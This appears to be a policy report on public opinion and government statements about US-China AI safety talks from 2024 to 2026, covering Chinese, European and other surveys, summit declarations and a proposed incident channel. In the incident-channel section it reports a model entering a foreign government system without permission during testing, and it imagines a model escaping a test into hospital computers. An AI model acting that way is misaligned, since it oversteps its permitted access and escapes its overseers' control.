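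This optimism may come partly from confidence in the state. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur that relays a CNN report, cites another Edelman result, that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, says in the article that people in China strongly believe the government would step in if anything went seriously wrong. Someone who believes this has little reason either to demand talks with Washington or to object if Beijing decides they are necessary.

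Qian suggests instead that what looks like enthusiasm may be fear. More than 24 million Chinese workers in the state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, as the government restructured its loss-making enterprises. In Qian's account, Chinese society learned from this and other upheavals that the only permissible response to disruption is to embrace it. The argument is about jobs, and there it is plausible, but it is difficult to test with an ordinary survey because a resigned person and an excited one would both tick "more beneficial than harmful". It also explains little about attitudes to catastrophic risks, which few people have lived through.

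People can be optimistic about AI and still support safety rules. When the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, asked whether every large AI model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, about 91% said yes. In the same survey, only 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted a pause on all large models. On these figures, the Chinese public would more readily accept an agreement on testing than one to slow down.

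### The students of 2024

The two results above come from *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), which also reports its own survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. The survey took place in April 2024, a month before American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI, in Geneva. Corvino and Li recruited students through "Treehole", online platforms open only to current students of each university, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through the messaging app WeChat.

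Of these students, 60.7% thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About 26% thought it would be safe regardless, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li's longer write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the 60.7% as students who disagreed that AI would develop safely. If so, they had to disagree with a statement to say that cooperation was needed. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, so the opposite wording might have produced a larger majority.

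But the question was about what safety requires, and a student could have thought cooperation necessary but also hopeless, or undesirable on China's terms. The students had volunteered and were far from typical of the country, though their opinions are interesting because many of them will go on to influential jobs. The survey also predates the Geneva meeting and the models that found security flaws in 2026, so it shows what one group thought before the subject was discussed at summits.

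The students worried little about losing control of AI. They ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as the least likely of five causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. A large majority still wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large systems, while 43% opposed it. Fear of extinction therefore can't have been the main reason most students supported cooperation. Their greatest concern about AI was surveillance, which is not an obvious topic for talks with Washington.

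### What people in China will tell a pollster

Researchers have good reason to doubt that Chinese respondents always give their real opinions. Some may give the answer that seems safe instead, which is called preference falsification. Kafura and colleagues warn of self-censorship in their survey, which might occur because strangers called people on numbers from four state-owned mobile networks to ask about foreign policy. The interviewers completed about one interview for every 92 numbers in the sample, so people who are unusually willing to talk to strangers are probably overrepresented.

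The Carter Center's *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey* notes that its results contradict each other in places, and takes this as a sign that it reached real people. This argument has some merit, since 1,002 people reciting an official line should give more similar answers. But contradictions also appear when respondents guess at the safe answer to each question separately. Many of the 61% who chose the mixed approach to the United States may have done so because it seemed the least risky of the three options.

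A list experiment can detect preference falsification because it lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without anyone learning who holds it. Researchers could use one to estimate how many people in a city distrust the government's handling of AI.

1. They recruit 1,000 people and divide them at random into two groups of 500.
2. Each person in the first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I used an AI app this week", "I own an electric car" and "I have visited Shanghai", and reports how many are true, without saying which.
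3. Each person in the second group reads the same three statements and a fourth, "I do not trust the government to keep AI safe", and also reports only a number.
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

Chance alone decided who joined which group, so both groups should on average count the harmless statements equally often. Any remaining difference comes from the fourth statement. If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.65, the difference is

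1.65 − 1.40 = 0.25,

which means that about 25% of people distrust the government's handling of AI. If only 10% say so when an interviewer asks them directly, then about 15% of people are hiding their distrust.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the numbers people report have a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8²/500 + 0.8²/500) = 0.051. That gives a margin of about 10 points, so the true share could be anywhere between 15% and 35%. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. The method also fails if the fourth statement alarms respondents into changing their count. And anyone who answers "four" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that hardly anyone would find all true.

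Political scientists have used list experiments in China to measure support for the government, and found less support than direct questions suggest. No survey of Chinese opinion on AI appears to have used one. Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, though answering on a student platform and being paid by app may have felt less official than a telephone call. Their students worried most about surveillance, which suggests some frankness because the Chinese state uses it heavily, but the question did not require anyone to criticize the state by name.

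How much political pressure distorts Chinese poll answers depends on the question. Saying that AI does more good than harm agrees with government policy, so some of the optimism in the polls may be politeness. Calling for AI cooperation with the United States has also been safe since Xi began doing so, and a poll about the new dialogue today would probably find a large majority in favor without showing much about what people really think. Answers that go against the official line deserve more weight, such as those of the third of students who would have paused a technology that Beijing wants to develop quickly.

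Preference falsification could explain part of the change in May 2025. A friendly answer about the United States became safer once Beijing had signed a tariff deal, so some respondents may have changed only what they were willing to say. A list experiment run before and after such an announcement could distinguish this from a real change in opinion.

### Whom Europeans trust to regulate AI

Respondents in Europe have less reason to hide their views. The best European data concern trust. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, including nine EU members and the United Kingdom, from the first half of 2025. Interviewers asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the percentage of respondents with at least some trust in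 each.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

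Across the nine EU members, a median of 54% trusted the EU, 34% trusted the United States and 25% trusted China. The United States led China by 24 points in Poland but by only 3 or 4 points in Spain, Greece and France, and Italians trusted the two about equally little. Europeans who trust neither power might want them to restrain each other through talks, or they might think Europe should make its own rules and ignore whatever the two agree. Pew's question does not distinguish between these views.

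Trust also varies by political allegiance and age. Among Germans with a favourable view of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Supporters of right-wing populist parties generally trusted the United States more than other people did. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, but only 21% of those aged 50 and over did.

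These figures may already be out of date. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) found that views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened, so most of the countries surveyed now see China more positively. People who like a country tend to trust it to regulate AI, so the American advantage in Europe has probably shrunk. But Pew did not repeat the trust question in Europe in 2026, and two opinions that are linked at one moment don't necessarily change together.

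### What Europeans fear from AI

Concern about AI is growing in parts of Europe. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose between 2025 and 2026 by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands and 6 in Hungary. It also found that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

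Gallup's survey of 37 countries seems to contradict Pew's. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern, whereas Pew found more excited people than concerned ones only in Israel. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. In Gallup's results, an average of 72% felt curious, happy or excited and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many people must have reported both kinds of feeling, and Gallup counted curiosity as positive. Pew asked people whether they were more excited, more concerned or equally both. Someone who was curious but mostly worried could therefore count as positive in Gallup's results and concerned in Pew's.

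In Britain, public worries about AI can be far from the subject of AI safety talks. The polling company Opinium surveyed the public, students and employers in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The college's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten members of the public worried about the economic effects of AI, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. Exchanging methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon would not address people's fears of losing their jobs.

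In the same survey, two-thirds of Britons wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. American voters give similar answers about rules at home. The result does not show whether Britons would accept the same slowdown as part of an international agreement, or if China did not join.

Europeans might serve as intermediaries between the United States and China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in its 2025 survey with the Carter Center that the Chinese public viewed the EU, Australia and Vietnam favourably. The Council inferred from these general attitudes that all three could help mediate US-China tensions, but this inference concerns the whole relationship, not AI specifically.

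### India and other countries

In the 2025 Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, the highest share of any public surveyed. Sixty-four percent trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. But fewer than half of Indians had heard or read anything about AI, so many must have been expressing confidence in their own government, or a friendly foreign one, rather than judging AI policy. Their answers are poor evidence of what they would think of talks between the United States and China.

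Elsewhere in Asia, 64% of Indonesians trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 7% of people in Japan. Nigerians trusted the United States and China equally, at 79% each, and Kenyans almost equally, at 62% and 61%. Publics that trust both powers may accept an agreement between them more readily than Europeans would, although they might also see less need for one.

In 2026, Pew asked its trust questions of 13,696 adults in 12 countries, most of them middle-income and none in Europe. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU (Pew Research Center, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). The figure for China was 27% in 2025, but the difference does not show that trust rose, because the two surveys covered different countries. The 2026 list includes Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, where trust in China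 is highest, and leaves out Japan and Poland, where very few people trust China. Only a second survey in the same countries could show a trend.

People can respect China's abilities without trusting its intentions. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. In 11 of those countries, including Britain, France and Canada, a clear majority believed that China was ahead of the United States in AI. Anyone who believes this has a practical reason to want China in the talks, since an agreement without the leading country would achieve little. Pollsters could ask whether people draw that conclusion.

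## What the American and Chinese governments have said and agreed

Officials announce their meetings and publish summaries afterwards, so a government's openness to AI talks is easier to check than a public's. American and Chinese officials held only two publicly confirmed formal exchanges on AI between May 2024 and early December 2026, one in Geneva and one in New York. Their presidents also discussed AI in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The formal exchanges count as participation, while almost everything the presidents agreed on is declaration. Neither government has made a commitment to the other on AI that requires it to give up something significant.

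### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department headed the American team of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator among the Chinese participants, but only in a supporting role.

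Geopolitechs attributes the mismatch to the governments' different views of what the talks were for. Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, so a meeting had some value even if it settled no technical questions. Washington saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. A Chinese diplomat trying to repair relations would see chip controls as an obvious topic because they were doing much of the damage, while an American expert on model safety would see them as a distraction.

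Accounts differ on what the Americans came to discuss. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Singer says the Americans tried to discuss AI's most extreme risks in detail. Singer also judges that the meeting made no meaningful progress. The two governments did not hold another formal dialogue on AI for 28 months.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's readout. The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. This is still the two governments' most precise joint statement on AI safety.

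The Lima sentence, which the press often misreports as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear weapons, covers only the decision to use them. It came up in a discussion of AI but does not mention AI. Either country could still let AI sort satellite warnings of an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions or draw up a list of targets, provided that a person gives the order. A president with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning would count as in control under the Lima sentence, even though most of what he knew would have come from the machine.

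The statement also included no means of verification, and neither government said it had to change anything to comply. It is a declaration, but an unusually good one, because both governments put it in writing in nearly the same words.

### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials described the outcome on AI differently. Bessent announced a "protocol" on AI safety. He called the exchange "wholesome" and said it was possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke only of a dialogue between the two governments. He wanted them to promote AI development as well as improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo's term described what followed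 more accurately, since a protocol would normally contain agreed procedures, whereas a dialogue commits the two sides only to meeting.

Both governments feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

After news in July that officials would meet on AI in September, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai. Each country's public could therefore hear that its own side was negotiating from strength, which makes talks easier to defend at home as long as people believe it. But Bessent said Washington can talk to Beijing because America is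 ahead, so his critics could cite a strong new Chinese model as a reason to stop.

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this a "first dialogue". The ministry meant the first within those consultations, since officials had already met about AI in Geneva. It was also the first under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said it would be.

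Little is known about what the teams discussed. They had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent praised the meeting, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The commerce ministry listed AI after tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

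Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva. As Treasury secretary and vice-premier, they can settle matters that those officials would have had to refer to their superiors. But neither is an AI specialist, and neither government appears to have said which experts came with them. It is unclear whether the two sides have fixed the mismatch in Geneva, where technical experts faced diplomats, or whether trade negotiators have replaced both groups.

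### The Washington summit and the plans for November

The Washington summit took place from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covered the AI results in two sentences, one on the incident channel and one on the dialogue to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits". According to UDN, the two sides had agreed on the channel at the New York talks a few days earlier. If that is right, the trade negotiators reached the agreement and the presidents approved it.

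CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the analysts it cited considered the steps important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The AI dialogue had met only once, so the analysts were describing what the groups might do.

On 28 September, Guo said that continued exchanges on AI were integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Geopolitechs describes a similar attitude in Geneva, where the Chinese government valued AI talks partly as a way to steady relations. Guo's phrase for the relationship comes from the May summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that summit based such a relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", while Guo based it on "respect, fairness, and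 reciprocity". The extra word matters because Chinese diplomats use "respect" to cover China's political system and its claims to Taiwan.

Two proposals for what the November round should discuss then appeared, one Chinese and one American. The Chinese one, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two countries agree on how to classify AI risks, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. It is commentary, not a ministry statement, but the account's access makes it a reasonable guide to what Beijing might raise.

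Bessent gave the American account on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit that promotes contacts between the two countries. He wanted the two governments to exchange testing methods, discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also expected that progress in AI would require the two countries "to engage in new areas of risk management". He said he was acting at Trump's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

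Both accounts mention incident warnings. Classifying risks also fits fairly well with testing models, because testers need to know which results to treat as dangerous. China wants to involve more countries, which Bessent did not mention.

### Shenzhen, the missing round and Miami

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But its account described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

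Bessent made the claim about military AI a day later, on CNBC. A Reuters report on AsiaOne (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Read literally, the first statement would require human involvement even in a drone's choice of route or a ship's automatic defence against a missile, while the second would leave both to the machine. His remarks also leave open what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

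No joint text settles these questions. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, but The Korea Times lists its subjects as reform of the United Nations, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, with no mention of AI. Xi may have agreed orally to something that Beijing did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific one about armies. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since everything in the Chinese readout fits it. Either way, the Shenzhen understanding has a much wider subject than the Lima sentence but is weaker, because only one government has stated it.

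By early December there was no readout of the talks due in November and no visible report that anyone had met. UDN gave the date as 27 November and wrote that teams had been working out the agenda and participants, in person and online, but no other outlet seems to have reported that date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Caixin wrote on 24 November only that the dialogue was due that month.

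UDN may have had the wrong date, the two sides may have postponed the round, or lower-level officials may have met without publicity. The governments might also count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which the White House's phrase "by November" would allow. The silence suggests that no senior officials met, since Xinhua and Bessent both publicized the New York talks within about a day. The 27th was also the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for Americans, and two days after Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. The promise of a November round was the first about the dialogue to have a deadline, so missing it would be a small sign that the talks are not yet routine.

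Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. They will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce there, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne, which does not mention AI as a topic for the meeting. Trade also has deadlines. The truce expires on 10 January, and China's suspension of its ban on selling certain minerals to the United States ends on 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). No similar deadline forces a decision on AI. The presidents could still do something useful in a few minutes, such as setting a new date for the AI dialogue or naming the offices that will run the incident channel.

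| Step | What happened | Level of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views and agreed on nothing specific | Participation |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed that their governments would talk about AI | Declaration |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI | Participation |
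| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | The presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Declaration |
| New York, 10 November 2026 | Bessent described what Washington wanted to discuss | Declaration by the United States |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi called for joint work on AI risks, and Bessent later reported an understanding on military AI | Declaration, with the military part on American word only |
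| Unknown place, 27 November 2026 | UDN reported the date of a further round in advance | Participation, if the round took place |

### How the two versions differ

There is no joint American and Chinese document on AI from 2026, so finding out what the two sides agreed means comparing their separate statements. These differ mostly in emphasis, except on military AI.

| Subject | United States | China |
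|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topics | Shared risks, misunderstandings, testing before release, human judgment | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | A direct way to tell the other side swiftly of a serious incident involving one's own models | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Military decisions | No major operation without a human, according to Bessent | AI should stay under human control, with no mention of armed forces |
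| Global rules | Trump opposes them | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting uses the longer term where it reports Trump's words. Beijing seems willing to let Trump use his term without adopting it. The difference in terms could lead officials to disagree later about the scope. For example, an accident with ordinary software that steers a power grid involves AI, but one could argue that it doesn't involve "super intelligence".

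"Benefits" is probably the most important word that appears on only one side of the comparison. Chinese officials can use it to raise anything they think keeps China from benefiting, which in Geneva meant export controls. Brookings lists China's access to American models and the link to chip controls among the questions the two sides still have to settle. An American delegation that came only to discuss testing would then face the same problem as in 2024.

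Bessent's list of topics is also more detailed than anything the Chinese government has published. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not include checks before release or human authority over important decisions. This doesn't mean Beijing rejects them, and Yuyuan Tantian's proposals are as detailed as Bessent's list. But no Chinese ministry has publicly committed to discussing either topic, so Beijing could decline without breaking a promise.

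### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two presidents have agreed on. Nobody outside the two governments can say how it would work if, for example, a model escaped from a test at an American company and got into computers at a Chinese hospital.

1. The company notices and tells the American government.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
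3. Someone in Washington sends a warning, and someone in Beijing receives it.
4. Chinese officials decide whether to believe the warning, what to ask for and what to do.

The public statements do not cover any of these steps in detail. Besides the missing threshold for reports, EconoTimes found no information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Staffing matters because an incident could happen at night in one of the capitals, and the person on duty would need the technical knowledge to understand the message and the authority to wake a minister.

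A recent case shows why a reporting threshold is hard to set. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably conclude that there was no serious harm and nothing to report to Beijing. But a Chinese official could just as reasonably want to know about it, because an American model had entered a foreign government's system without permission and the next system might be Chinese.

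If the threshold were low, the channel would fill with minor events and the two governments might stop taking its warnings seriously. A high threshold would mean they heard only about disasters and learned nothing from near misses. Yuyuan Tantian makes the related argument that reporting is needed to build a collection of cases, without which nobody can work out how the risks develop.

According to Sputnik, Bessent said that either side "can promptly warn the other", which does not oblige either side to do so. Yuyuan Tantian proposes binding rules, with deadlines, a list of the information that governments must share and consequences for a government that fails to report. This may surprise Americans who assume that Beijing would resist binding procedures. But a state-linked commentator can propose obligations more freely than a ministry can accept them, and the Chinese government might be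 reluctant to report a failure at one of its own companies.

Cold War agreements show that such gaps can be filled. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also refers to Cold War crisis contacts. He warns that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

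The United States and China may find it harder to agree on a duty to respond than on a duty to warn. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a telephone line existed. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way unless the two governments agree beforehand that answering is not a political concession. Sending each other weekly test messages would be easy and would at least show whether anyone is there to answer.

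Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He adds that distrust could hinder even these exchanges.

### Pressures in Washington

Trump said in Shenzhen that he supports the dialogue and dislikes regulation. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow rules that destroyed AI's potential. He called AI "almost completely good". But he said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", according to VOA.

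These positions are compatible as long as the talks remain modest. The two governments can warn each other about incidents and compare testing methods without regulating anyone. The positions would be harder to reconcile if the governments tried to agree on which tests a company must pass before it releases a model. Trump would then have to impose on American companies a rule he had negotiated with China, and his opponents could call that globalist regulation with some justification.

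His administration is also divided. Bessent had publicly described differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how far to restrict chips. After Shenzhen he played them down, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to the same Reuters report on AsiaOne. The disagreement affects the dialogue because the Treasury leads the talks but Commerce writes the export rules that Beijing complains about. In 2025 Commerce also turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, so Bessent will probably need Lutnick's experts if he wants to compare testing methods with China.

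Washington and Beijing have had a similar problem with a memorandum to prevent military accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit. According to The Korea Times, differing views within the American administration have slowed work on it. The memorandum is not an AI agreement, but the delay suggests how disagreement among officials can hold up a president's promise. Even so, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official and long a hard-liner on China, defended diplomacy between the leaders in early December and described the administration as willing to "make a deal of some kind".

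A new Congress will take office in January after the November midterm elections. Qiu Wenxing, the second-ranking diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, expects "different political dynamics" in the new Congress and plans to meet new members from both parties, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. This month, lawmakers intend to add several restrictions on chips for China to the annual defence bill. Other lawmakers are more worried about American companies. VOA quotes Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A member with her views might support talks with China as a route to a joint pause, but the measures she called for were domestic.

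Congress cannot easily forbid a president to talk to a foreign leader, but it can restrict what his officials do afterwards. Since 2011, a provision in spending laws has barred NASA from cooperating directly with China unless it meets special conditions. A similar provision for AI could stop American testers from meeting Chinese ones to exchange testing methods, even if Trump and Xi wanted them to. No such proposal appears to be under discussion.

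### Pressures in Beijing

Disagreements within the Chinese government may exist, but they are much harder to see because its officials do not air them on television. The evidence is mostly what ministries choose to emphasize, and they regularly emphasize developing AI and having a say in the rules for it.

Chinese officials rarely mention the dangers of AI without also mentioning its uses. Guo paired "development" with "governance" in May, and the September announcement paired "risks" with "benefits". A government that wants AI to strengthen its economy has reason to mention both. That aim also limits what Chinese negotiators could accept, since a safety measure that slowed Chinese companies more than American ones would conflict with it. On 1 December the commerce ministry, which announced the New York dialogue on AI, accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI development with its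 rules on chips and computing power (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*).

The wish for a say in global rules is also in tension with talks between only two countries. On 16 November, asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). But a dialogue between the two strongest AI powers is itself rather exclusive, and the countries that joined China's AI partnerships in July could ask why Beijing discusses the most serious dangers with Washington and not with them.

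When a reporter asked Guo in September whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he described it as one important path and the United Nations as the main channel. Xi had likewise called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. This position lets Beijing talk to Washington without appearing to abandon its other partners, but it also ties the dialogue to a larger effort to govern AI globally, which Trump rejects.

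Two governments can agree only on terms that each could persuade people at home to accept. Voluntary warnings and a comparison of testing methods seem to meet that condition. Beijing could win support at home for common rules under the United Nations, but Trump could not. Relief from chip controls in return for safety measures might suit Beijing, but many in Washington would oppose it, including Singer, who supports the talks. A Chinese commentator with official connections has proposed compulsory reporting with deadlines, and no American official has publicly ruled it out.

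## European governments, the United Nations and other countries

Europe is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China, but a European government brought American and Chinese officials together on AI safety half a year before the two countries met alone in Geneva. Since then, European governments have kept calling for international rules on AI, while their own talks with China have mostly been about other subjects.

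### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 despite objections from his own party. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued in a speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

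On the second day, Britain brought together AI companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. They agreed that governments should help test new models before release. So Britain was willing to discuss the dangers with China but did not include it in the testing, where officials learn most about what a model can do.

Three more summits followed, and the four main parties signed in a different pattern almost every time.

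| Summit text | United States | China | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

These texts contained different commitments, so counting signatures would be a poor way to measure openness to AI safety talks. In Seoul, ministers committed to working out when a model's risks become severe enough to require special measures. China attended but did not sign. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which was mainly about access to AI, sustainability and inclusion. It required very little of China on the most serious dangers.

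The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American frontier models, often before release, so it would be odd to rank Britain below China just because it did not sign this statement.

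At the New Delhi summit, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration whose commitments were all voluntary. The signatories included countries that had declined to sign an earlier summit's declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said there that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. By then the organizers had renamed the summit series twice, from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", and broadened its agenda accordingly. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

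### What Europe discusses with China

France went further than most European countries by issuing a joint declaration with China on AI and global governance when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. The EU's main forum for discussing AI with China is the High-Level Digital Dialogue, which covered the subject in Beijing in September 2023 and does not appear to have met since. The only joint text from the EU-China summit in July 2025 was about climate. British prime minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, but the results he announced mainly concerned visas, whisky tariffs and investment.

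In 2026 disputes over other issues took up most of the EU's time with Beijing. At annual security consultations in March, European officials told visiting Chinese officials that China's stance on Russia's war in Ukraine continued to affect the relationship, according to *Security and Defence* (2026), a report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A meeting planned for 23 June in Beijing was called off at short notice. *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?* (Bermingham, 2026) described ties as deteriorating almost daily.

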